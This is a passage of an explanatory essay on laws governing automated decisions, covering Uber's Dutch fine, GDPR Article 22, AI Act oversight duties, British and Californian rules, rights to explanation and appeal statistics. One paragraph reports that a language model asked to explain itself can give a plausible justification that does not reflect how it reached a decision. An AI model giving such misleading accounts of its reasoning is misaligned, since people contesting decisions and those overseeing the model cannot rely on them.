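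The case began in 2020, when a French human rights organisation complained to the French regulator on behalf of 171 Uber drivers. The Dutch authority took over the investigation because Uber has its European headquarters in Amsterdam. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, the authority found that between 2018 and 2022 Uber's software temporarily deactivated drivers' accounts for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and permanently deactivated them if the ratings stayed low. The authority also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about these automated decisions.

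*Automated decisions* (2026), from the French regulator CNIL, explains that Uber's deactivations of drivers' accounts counted as automated because no human intervened in the process. They were significant because drivers with a blocked account couldn't earn anything through Uber.

Human input into a score doesn't make the resulting decision a human one. Passengers gave the low ratings, but a passenger who gives two stars after a bad trip isn't deciding whether the driver should lose his work, and probably doesn't know that the rating could have that effect.

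Uber's systems suspended some drivers on suspicion of fraud because they seemed to have taken unnecessary detours to raise the fare. A person reviewing the trip might have found that the direct road was closed.

Uber strongly disagrees with the decision. It says that its policies include human reviews and let drivers dispute suspensions. It also says that the fraud suspensions were usually brief and that it never permanently deactivated a driver without a human review.

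The disagreement about permanent deactivations is mainly factual, and records of what Uber's staff did before each account closed ought to settle it. Uber's reported defence of the temporary ones is weaker. If a human looks at a case only after the software has suspended the driver, that review may correct a mistake, but no human took part in the original decision. Uber would then have to argue that the suspension was too short to affect the driver significantly. That may be true of an hour on a quiet morning, but it is hard to believe when a driver who depends on fares to pay rent is suspended for a weekend.

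Uber also considers the fine disproportionate, partly because it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That number covers one year out of five and excludes fraud suspensions, so it doesn't show how many people the practice affected. The fine is so large compared with the number of drivers because the authority calculated it as a fraction of Uber's 2025 turnover. As of 8 October 2026, Uber had stopped the violations and appealed against the fine, and no court had given a final judgment.

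An earlier case against Uber is more useful for judging whether a human reviewer's role is only nominal. Several drivers whom Uber had dismissed for alleged fraud sued the company in Amsterdam. The lower court accepted Uber's account that its employees had investigated the cases. In April 2023 the appeal court disagreed, holding that Uber, which had the records, had to show that its employees' involvement was much more than symbolic and had not done so.

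Under the EU's 2024 directive on platform work, a human must make any decision to suspend or terminate a worker's account, and the platform cannot rely on the exceptions in Article 22 of the GDPR. The directive also protects the people who oversee a platform's automated systems from dismissal or discipline for doing that job. A caseworker who fears the consequences of overriding a score would benefit from the same protection, but the directive covers only platform work. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to incorporate it into national law.

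### The attempt to rewrite Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed loosening Article 22 as part of the "Digital Omnibus", a package of changes to the EU's digital laws. The new wording would have stated when automated decisions are allowed, instead of stating a right not to be subject to them. Automation could also have counted as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made the same decision.

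The second change matters more. Under the authorities' guidelines, automation isn't "necessary" if the organisation could reasonably achieve the same purpose in a way that intrudes less on people's privacy. A lender with enough staff to review its applications might therefore struggle to rely on the contract exception. Under the Commission's wording, having enough staff would no longer weaken the lender's case for using the exception.

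The case for the change is reasonable. Many people want an answer about a small loan within seconds, and an openly automated decision with a right to human intervention may protect them better than a clerk who approves every automated recommendation. But the requirement that automation be "necessary" would then do little to restrain a company that had designed its service around it. The proposal would have had little effect on the benefits office, because it has no contract with claimants.

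The member states, which negotiate through the Council of the EU, soon resisted the rewrite. The Council's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), a draft dated 20 February, removed it, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft*. EDRi welcomed the deletion and urged negotiators not to reopen the matter.

The Council agreed its final negotiating position on 21 October. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* and a summary by the Society for Computers & Law (SCL) both describe the position's changes to the GDPR without mentioning automated decisions. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that the member states kept the deletion, since a rewritten Article 22 would have been a prominent change.

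The European Parliament had not yet adopted its own position in late November, according to Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026), a law firm's newsletter. Negotiations can't begin until it does. Article 22 therefore still applies in its original form, and Parliament could revive the Commission's version.

### The AI Act's duties on oversight

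Adding a reviewer can take a decision outside Article 22, but the EU's AI Act of 2024 usually still applies to the tool. The Act's list of high-risk uses of AI includes recruiting staff, assessing people's credit and helping public authorities to grant, reduce or withdraw benefits. A tool on the list can be exempt from the high-risk rules if it doesn't materially influence decisions, but not if it profiles people. A model that scores claimants on their likelihood of fraud profiles them, so the office can't claim this exemption by describing the score as only advice.

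The Act divides responsibility for oversight between the provider and the deployer.

| | Provider (Article 14) | Deployer (Article 26) |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | Design the tool so that overseers can understand its abilities and limits and interpret its output | Choose overseers with the necessary competence and training |
| Overriding | Make it possible to disregard, override or reverse the output, and to stop the system | Give overseers the necessary authority |
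| Over-reliance | Enable overseers to stay aware of automation bias | Give overseers the necessary support |
| Everyday use | Identify oversight measures for the deployer to carry out | Follow the instructions, monitor the tool and keep its logs for at least six months |

This division suits the benefits office fairly well because each duty falls on the organisation that can fulfil it. The caseworker depends on the software firm to provide an override button, but the firm can't stop his manager from discouraging him from using it.

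Article 14 is unusual in naming automation bias, and it specifically mentions tools that give people recommendations. But the provider only has to enable overseers to remain aware of the bias. A warning on the login screen might be enough, though experiments with trained physicians suggest that knowing a tool makes mistakes doesn't reliably stop people from following them. Neither article requires anyone to measure how often overseers accept wrong advice.

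Neither article mentions time. An overseer who has 12 minutes for a check that takes half an hour may be competent, trained and formally free to override the tool, but still unable to do the check properly. A claimant's lawyer could argue that "necessary support" includes a manageable caseload. The provider could also state in its instructions that each high score needs half an hour of review. The deployer has to follow the instructions, so a manager who allowed 12 minutes would not be following them. But a provider that wants to sell its tool as a way to save time has a reason to leave this out.

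The Act is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. Lawmakers could have required the same for decisions about benefits or dismissals, but it would have cost far more because organisations make so many of them.

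Most of this doesn't apply yet. The high-risk duties were due to apply in August 2026 for uses such as employment and benefits, and in August 2027 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The AI part of the Omnibus, adopted on 29 June 2026 according to SCL, moved those dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The Act as passed in 2024 also gave public authorities until August 2030 to make the tools they already used comply. Until the duties apply, a claimant would have to rely mainly on the GDPR and national law.

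### Britain's permission with safeguards

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but has since replaced its version of Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose rules on automated decisions took effect in February 2026, organisations may generally automate significant decisions, but they must tell the person affected about the decision and let her comment on it, obtain human intervention and contest it. The old restriction still applies mainly to decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity.

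The Act defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement", which puts into legislation what the European authorities had said in guidelines. Anyone judging whether involvement was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision relied on profiling. This is consistent with the SCHUFA ruling, because a reviewer who gives great weight to a profile contributes less of her own judgment. Ministers can also make regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement, so the test may change without a new Act.

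The British data protection regulator says in its guidance on AI that reviewers should weigh up and interpret the recommendation, consider all the available data and take additional factors into account. If they routinely agree with the system and can't show that they have genuinely assessed its output, their decisions may count as solely automated. Frequent agreement is therefore only a reason to ask for evidence, which seems right because a reviewer should often agree with a very accurate tool.

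The British approach weakens the incentive to employ a nominal reviewer, because an organisation that automates openly no longer needs one of the three exceptions for most decisions. Some incentive remains, since an organisation can still avoid the safeguards by claiming that a human was meaningfully involved. The drawback of the reform is that a claimant can now face a fully automated refusal that Article 22 would have prohibited, and has to ask for a human to intervene.

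### California's three-part test

California's privacy regulator has written the most explicit definition of human involvement. Its regulations cover significant decisions about matters such as jobs, loans, housing and healthcare, and businesses must comply from 1 January 2027. A decision has human involvement only if the reviewer:

1. knows how to interpret the tool's output and use it to make the decision,
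2. reviews and analyses the output together with any other relevant information, and
3. has the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

If a business meets all three parts of the definition, its tool falls outside the rules on automated decisions, and the business doesn't have to give notice or let people opt out. Many businesses will presumably write procedures to match the definition for this reason. A training certificate and a written policy could satisfy the first and third parts. The second is harder to fake because it concerns what the reviewer does in each case.

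Under California's test, the weight a person gives the score doesn't matter. A loan officer who reads the whole application and then follows the score 99 times out of 100 has still been involved. An earlier draft of the rules would have included tools whose output was a key factor in a human's decision, which is close to the SCHUFA ruling's "draws strongly", but the regulator dropped that part in 2025. The loan officer's bank could therefore be outside California's rules, while under EU law the credit agency that supplied the score would be making an automated decision.

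In October 2025 California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that would have prohibited employers from relying solely on software to discipline or dismiss workers. If an employer relied mainly on software, a human reviewer would have had to gather other relevant information, such as a manager's evaluation or the worker's own work. California's SB 947, due to take effect on 1 July 2027, again addresses discipline and dismissal.

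Such rules also matter to people whose job is to review decisions. An insurance company's software might record that one claims handler takes twice as long as her colleagues and recommend a warning. If her manager issued the warning without finding out that she was slower because she had been checking doubtful scores, the company would be punishing her for the review that other laws require. A manager who looked at her files might notice why she took longer.

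### The caseworker who almost always agrees

Suppose the caseworker receives 1,000 high fraud scores in a year and holds the payment in 970 of those cases. His override rate would be 3% whether he clicked through without opening most of the files or read every file and found that the tool was nearly always right.

| Rule | He rarely opens the file | He reads every file |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22, under the authorities' guidelines | An automated decision, which needs one of the exceptions | A human decision |
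| The SCHUFA ruling | The score is probably the decision, at least if an outside firm supplies it | Arguable, because the office may still draw strongly on the score |
| EU AI Act, once its duties apply | A high-risk tool, and the office may be failing in its duty to provide proper oversight | Still a high-risk tool, with oversight that is probably adequate |
| British Act | An automated decision, allowed with safeguards unless it uses sensitive data | A human decision |
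| California's regulations, if he worked for a large private company | An automated decision, with duties of notice and usually an opt-out | A human decision, outside the rules |

A claim for housing support will often contain information about a disability. If the British tool used that information, the office would need more than the ordinary safeguards to automate the decision. California's regulations apply only to businesses, so a public benefits office there would not have to follow them.

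The office could also reduce the consequences of the score by continuing to pay the rent while it investigated. It could then argue that a high score no longer had a significant effect on the claimant. This wouldn't help a family that investigators kept visiting for no good reason, but it would prevent the most serious harm while the caseworker did his checks.

Under the GDPR, the office must be able to show that it complies with the law. The easiest evidence to examine is probably the staff roster. If the caseworker has 40 claims a day and a proper check takes half an hour, checking them all would take 20 hours a day. Without interviewing him or opening the software, a regulator could conclude from those two figures that he wasn't checking most claims properly.

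An independent check of the scores would show whether 970 agreements out of 1,000 is too many. Suppose the office has other staff reinvestigate a random sample and finds that about 20% of the high scores are wrong, or about 200 in the year. Even if all 30 of the caseworker's overrides were correct, he followed about 170 wrong scores. If the sample showed that only 3% were wrong, the same 30 overrides could mean he caught every mistake.

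The claim files should contain some trace of the reviewer's work. A note such as "Both moves followed evictions, confirmed by phone with the landlord" could only have come from someone who looked beyond the score, while "score reviewed and confirmed" could appear on any claim. Records of which documents the reviewer opened, and for how long, are useful but easier to manipulate, since a file can stay open while he answers email. Planting claims with wrong scores would test his review more directly.

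Evidence that caseworkers have the authority to override scores has to come from what happened when they used it. The office could show how many scores each caseworker overrode, whether managers reversed those decisions, and whether anyone received a poor appraisal afterwards. A manual that permits overrides is very weak evidence of that authority if nobody in the office has overridden a score for two years.

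Collecting all this would put the caseworker under close surveillance, and he might start writing long notes to protect himself instead of phoning claimants. Checking a random sample of claims would be less intrusive than recording every click. The office could also publish results for the whole team without naming anyone, and those results would be enough to show a court whether its reviewers usually change wrong decisions.

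## Notice, explanation and the right to challenge a decision

A regulator can ask the benefits office for its staff roster and claim files, but the claimant has only a letter saying that her housing support has been withheld. To get the money, she must find out that a score played a part, learn why it was high, correct any wrong data behind it, reach someone who can change the decision and, if that fails, turn to a tribunal or regulator. She could give up at any step. If four out of five people got through each step, only about a third would get through all five (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

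### Learning that a tool was used

People rarely ask about software if they don't suspect it was used. In April 2025, a research firm surveyed 1,480 Dutch residents for the country's data protection authority, according to PPC Land's *Most Dutch people do not know their rights when algorithms decide*. Respondents read short scenarios and judged whether algorithms that process personal data were involved. 87% thought they probably were when someone browsed for party supplies and then saw advertisements for them. Only 39% thought so when several large companies rejected a job applicant, and 36% when a man was never invited to view social housing.

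The housing scenario came from a real case. The man requested his data and learned that software had screened him out because it had miscalculated his income. Without that request, he might have kept blaming the length of the queue.

Under the GDPR, organisations must tell people, without waiting for a request, if they make significant decisions about them solely by automated means. That duty may not cover a claimant whose caseworker really weighed the tool's score before deciding. From December 2027, the EU's AI Act will require deployers of high-risk tools to tell people even when a tool only assists with a decision about them.

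Colorado's SB 26-189, which was signed in May 2026 and applies from 1 January 2027, is similarly broad. According to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), it covers software whose scores or recommendations materially influence decisions about matters such as jobs, housing, loans, insurance and public benefits. A legal commentary on Mondaq points out that genuine human review exempts a tool under California's human-involvement test but doesn't necessarily exempt it under Colorado's law.

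Deployers in Colorado must give notice when a person first deals with the tool, and again within 30 days of an adverse outcome. The second notice must describe the decision and the tool's role in it, and explain how to request more information, personal data and a human review. The second notice is probably more useful, because people have little reason to study a notice before a decision has gone against them, but 30 days is a long time to wait for someone with rent due.

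Australia has chosen a weaker form of notice. From 10 December 2026, organisations must include key details of their automated decision-making in their privacy policies (Gregor, 2025, *Automated Decision Making*). An affected person would have to read the policy and work out that it applied to her, so its main readers may be journalists and advice workers. The government also supports a right to request meaningful information about significant automated decisions, but had not published the details when Gregor wrote.

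### Obtaining reasons

Article 15 of the GDPR lets people ask an organisation for the personal data it holds about them. In the Dutch authority's view this includes scores, so the claimant should be able to obtain her score of 87 whether a person or a system made the decision. The article guarantees her "meaningful information about the logic involved" only if the decision was solely automated.

The leading ruling on what that information must contain is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her as not creditworthy enough. The agency told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight. It also gave her a score that, according to the Vienna court hearing the case, suggested very good credit.

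The Court held that she was entitled to a concise, intelligible explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. She must be able to understand which of her data the agency used, and the agency must explain its system even if it is complicated. If the real assessment differed from the one she received, the agency must explain the difference.

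An expert appointed by the Vienna court had wanted her to also get the formula, the value assigned to each of her factors, and a list of the scores that the same rule produced in the six months before and after hers. She could have used these to test whether the agency's account was true. A short explanation in plain words is easier to read, but it doesn't let her check that.

The Court requires a company that wants to withhold trade secrets or other people's data to show the information to the regulator or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. An Austrian law had, as a rule, denied people access whenever it would compromise a trade secret. The Court held that a country can't settle the matter in advance like this, because the regulator or court has to balance the interests in each case.

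Organisations may also fear that explanations will help people cheat. The benefits office might say that fraudsters would stop changing address if they knew that moves raised the score. Under the Dutch data protection authority's draft guidance of April 2026, a general concern about cheating or trade secrets is not enough to justify limiting an explanation, and an organisation that does limit one must tell the person so and say why (Hogan Lovells, *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM*, 2026). The office could perhaps keep the exact weights secret, but it would still have to tell the claimant that her moves counted against her.

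Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation even when a decision isn't fully automated. It applies when a deployer bases a decision on the output of a listed high-risk system, and the decision significantly affects someone in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. AlgoSoc, a research programme, expects the article to have limited practical impact because it covers only high-risk systems and "lingers in the shadow" of the GDPR right. This may underestimate the article, since many decisions about jobs and benefits involve both a high-risk tool and a person who approves the decision. But a deployer could argue that nobody can rely on Article 86 until the main rules for high-risk systems apply.

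People who post on platforms have a separate right to reasons. Under Article 17 of the Digital Services Act, a platform that restricts a video or suspends an account for breaking its rules must explain why and disclose any role that automation played. The duty applies however the platform reached the decision, so there is no need to argue about whether a human was really involved. It doesn't cover a video that ranks low only because a model predicts that few people will watch it.

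### Counterfactual explanations

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the Court suggested that it might be enough to tell a person how far different data would have changed her result. Researchers call this a *counterfactual explanation*. As Ji recounts, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2018) used it to shift attention from how a system works to what would need to change for the result to be different.

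Suppose a lender uses the following rule, with amounts in thousands of euros, and approves anyone who scores at least 20:

score = 0.5 × income − debt

An applicant with an income of 40 and a debt of 5 scores 15, so the lender refuses her. The lender could tell her that she would have passed with an income of 50 (25 − 5 = 20), or with no debt (20 − 0 = 20). Both statements are easy to understand and don't disclose the formula.

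Many other combinations reach 20, such as an income of 42 and a debt of 1, so the lender has to choose which to mention. It could choose the smallest change, but which change is smallest depends on how it compares a euro of extra income with a euro of repaid debt.

The advice may be impractical. An income of 50 means a 25% pay rise, and an applicant who could easily repay €5,000 might not need a loan. Changing one figure can also change the other. If she borrowed €3,000 for a car to get to a job that paid 50, her score would be 25 − 8 = 17, and the lender would refuse her again. Ji describes later research that looks for changes within a person's control and accounts for how one change affects another.

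Advice can also go out of date. The applicant might spend a year paying off her debt and return with a score of 20, but by then the pass mark might be 22. The lender could promise to honour its advice for a fixed period, but if it had raised the mark because too many borrowers were defaulting, it would bear the risk of lending to her.

A more serious problem is that good advice can leave an unfair rule unquestioned. Suppose the rule also takes 5 points from anyone who lives in a poor district. A resident with an income of 40 and no debt scores 15, while someone with the same finances outside the district scores 20. The lender can truthfully tell the resident that she needs an income of 50 without mentioning the district. Ji objects that research on such advice usually begins after the target, such as credit or admission, has been fixed.

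The Dutch draft describes a Finnish man who asked why a lender had automatically rejected him. He learned that he would have got the loan if he had been a woman, or if his mother tongue had been Swedish. This explanation couldn't help him qualify for a loan, but it gave him strong grounds for a complaint. A lender that mentions only what applicants can change will leave out the factors most likely to reveal discrimination.

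The claimant in the benefits office needs this second kind of information too. She can't undo her two moves, but if she learns that they raised her score, she can send the eviction notices.

### Models that nobody can explain

The lender's rule is easy to explain because it has two factors, and each changes the score by a steady amount in one direction. According to PPC Land's *Dutch DPA opens consultation on explaining automated decisions to individuals* (2026), the Dutch draft describes a spectrum from such models to opaque ones, in which many factors interact in ways that no current technique can recover.

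For models in between, software can estimate how much each factor contributed to a person's result, or search for counterfactuals. But the draft cites a study that found none of these techniques yet explains a decision fully enough for the person to check it, so organisations may have to add their own information.

The authority also rejects asking a language model to explain itself. A model that gives 3 as the square root of 9 can add that 3 times 3 is 9, which justifies the answer but doesn't describe how the model produced it. If a model rejected a job applicant and then wrote a sensible paragraph about her lack of experience, she couldn't tell whether her experience had affected the result.

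Under the draft, an organisation must establish before deploying an opaque model whether it will be able to explain the decisions at all. The commentary on Mondaq says this suggests that lawful automated decisions may be practically impossible with an opaque language model, but argues that the laws generally don't require perfect explainability. A company can still describe the data it used, its policies, the model version, its testing and the available human review.

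The reply is right that nobody has to publish source code, and the Court of Justice didn't ask for formulas either. But most of the items on that list describe precautions rather than the reasons for a decision. An applicant who learns that the company tested version 4.2 of its model still doesn't know why it rejected her, so she has nothing specific to contest.

A company could instead keep the language model out of the decision. The model might extract an applicant's income and debt from her payslips and bank statements, and the simple rule would then produce the score. She could check the score by checking those two numbers and some arithmetic. Some decisions, such as judging a covering letter, are hard to reduce to a rule, and the company may have to leave those to a person.

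CPDP's *The Right to an Explanation in Automated Decision Making*, an announcement for a May 2026 workshop, indicates that the authority planned to publish its final guidance later that year. The draft covers only decisions that are solely automated, so a company might respond by adding a human reviewer, who would find the model's output just as hard to explain.

### Correcting data and reaching a reviewer

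Sometimes the reasons reveal a plain mistake. If the lender's records still showed a debt of 5 that the applicant had already repaid, correcting them would raise her score from 15 to 20. The GDPR gives people a right to have wrong data corrected, and Colorado's law does the same for factually incorrect data. Someone then has to recalculate the score and make a new decision, so the applicant should ask for that as well.

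Correction is less useful against a prediction. The claimant did move twice, and she can't easily prove the estimate of 87 false. She needs someone to consider whether the facts justify the suspicion.

Article 22(3) of the GDPR gives people the right to obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest an automated decision, but only when an organisation automates the decision because of a contract or with the person's consent. If a law authorises the automation, as a benefits office would need, that law must provide its own safeguards. In a Dutch survey, 37% of respondents didn't know about the right to human intervention. The same share believed in a right "not to be treated by a computer", which the researchers had made up.

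In Colorado, people can request meaningful human review and reconsideration, but only "to the extent commercially reasonable", according to Legal 500's *Automated Decisions: State Requirements and Federal Challenges* (2026). An employer that rejects 20,000 applicants a year could argue that reviewing their cases would cost too much, which would make review hardest to get where a tool is used to reject the most people. In California, a business that offers a qualifying human appeal may not have to let people opt out of the tool, which gives businesses an incentive to offer one.

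A reviewer who sees the 87 and a colleague's decision may defer to them, so the office could ask someone who has seen neither to decide the claim from scratch.

Many people never challenge an adverse decision. In the Dutch survey, 19% said that an organisation had made an adverse decision about them that it couldn't explain. Of these, 44% complained to the organisation, 5% contacted the data protection authority, and 39% didn't complain at all. Of those who didn't complain, 31% didn't know they could, 27% didn't know where or how, and 18% saw no point.

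These percentages come from only about 280 people, and some of the decisions may not have involved software. Only 15% of the panel members who received the questionnaire completed it. If those who did were more interested in the subject than other people, the survey probably understates how many give up.

### Appealing outside the organisation

A data protection authority can order the office to explain its score, but it usually can't decide whether the claimant is entitled to housing support. A social security tribunal can decide entitlement, but may not be able to investigate the software. The claimant may need to go to both, and each has its own forms and deadlines.

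The Austrian case shows how long this can take, and few people would persist that long over a €10 phone contract. In October 2019 a court found that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the GDPR, and its decision became final. When the woman tried to enforce it, the city authority refused, saying the company had done enough, although it had sent her nothing more. She went to court again, and the Court of Justice answered that court's questions in February 2025. She had helped establish an important right for everyone else, but after more than five years the dispute over her own explanation still had to go back to Vienna.

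In Colorado, people depend on the state's attorney general to enforce the new law, because it doesn't give them a new right to sue. Until 2030, the attorney general must give a company 60 days to fix a violation before taking action, if a fix seems possible. A court order of 27 April 2026 currently restricts enforcement further. The order arose from a lawsuit that xAI, which makes the Grok models, brought against the state's earlier AI law. The US Department of Justice intervened in the case. According to the National Law Review, xAI and the attorney general jointly asked for the pause in enforcement.

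The order bars the attorney general from investigating or pursuing violations of the old law or its replacement that occur no later than 14 days after the court rules on a request for a preliminary injunction. The company doesn't have to file that request until 28 days after Colorado adopts its final rules, and the state was still working on them in the autumn. The law itself remains in place, but if a landlord's software rejects a tenant in January 2027 and she never gets a notice, the attorney general may be unable to act on it, even after the court rules.

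### What appeal statistics can show

Health insurance in the United States provides some of the best figures on how often people challenge refusals. Medicare Advantage plans are private plans for people in the public Medicare programme, and they often require approval before treatment. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), by the health policy organisation KFF, used official data and found that insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million requests in 2024. KFF also analyses claims under plans sold on the federal marketplace HealthCare.gov. Its *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* gives the denial rate for these claims, and the appeal figures come from a KFF passage that Likelier quotes.

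| | Denied | Denials appealed | Appeals that succeeded, at least in part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage, requests for approval, 2024 | 7.7% | 11.5% | 80.7% |
| Traditional Medicare, requests for approval, 2022 | 27.6% | 6.4% | 28.7% |
| HealthCare.gov plans, in-network claims, 2024 | 19% | Under 1% | 34% |

The figures cover all denials. Some insurers use AI to review requests, but the data don't show which denials it influenced, so the figures are evidence about appeals in general but not about the effect of AI.

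In Medicare Advantage, 80.7% of appeals succeed, but patients or their representatives appeal only about 11 or 12 of every 100 denials. Insurers reverse about nine of those 100 denials, and the other 91 stand, nearly all because nobody challenged them. An insurer could therefore avoid paying for most of what it wrongly refused, despite losing most appeals.

We also can't infer from the success rate how many of the unchallenged denials were wrong. If the same rate applied to them, there would have been about 2.9 million more wrong denials in 2024. The true number is probably lower, because people are more likely to appeal when they have a strong case. KFF adds that some appeals may succeed only because the first request lacked the right documents. But if even 20% of the unchallenged denials were wrong, that would be about 730,000, nearly twice as many as the insurers reversed.

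A low success rate for appeals would not be reassuring either. Reviewers may uphold 66% of appealed marketplace denials because the insurers were right, or because the reviewers defer to the first decision. An external review could help settle this, but in 2023 marketplace customers requested one for only 3% of the internal appeals they lost, about 5,000 cases, according to KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2023*.

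To find out whether its appeals catch most mistakes, an organisation has to check decisions that nobody appealed. The benefits office could ask experienced staff to reconsider 200 unchallenged refusals, chosen at random. If 40 proved wrong, about one in five unchallenged refusals would be a mistake, and the office would know that people with good cases weren't appealing. It could also pay those 40 people what they were owed.

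### Complaints on behalf of many people

A group can remove some of the obstacles that make individuals give up. The claimant may see nothing odd in her own refusal, but an advice centre with 200 similar letters might notice that most of the families had recently moved. It can hire one lawyer and one statistician for all the families, and it knows where to complain. Under the GDPR, people can authorise a non-profit organisation to complain for them, and countries may let such organisations act without anyone's authorisation. The complaint that led to Uber's fine began this way.

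Group complaints still depend on a regulator with the staff and the will to pursue them. In a July 2026 letter welcoming the Dutch authority's new chair, Amnesty International and Bits of Freedom asked for more enforcement because organisations complied poorly with privacy law (*Welkomstbrief aan de nieuwe voorzitter van de Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens*, 2026). The Uber complaint took six years to produce a fine. Fines go to the state, so the drivers would need to claim compensation separately.

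A collective case also suits mistakes in a tool's general rules better than mistakes about one person's circumstances. If the tool counts every change of address as a sign of fraud, one ruling could settle the point for everyone, but somebody still has to read a claimant's file to decide whether a particular deposit was an insurance payout.

In Robodebt, the department accepted tribunal decisions in individual cases but kept sending notices to other people. A court or regulator that finds a general fault should therefore require the organisation to reopen every case the fault affected, including those of people who never complained. The benefits office can search its own records for everyone whose score rose because they moved, which no claimants' group could do, and it can start without waiting for a court.
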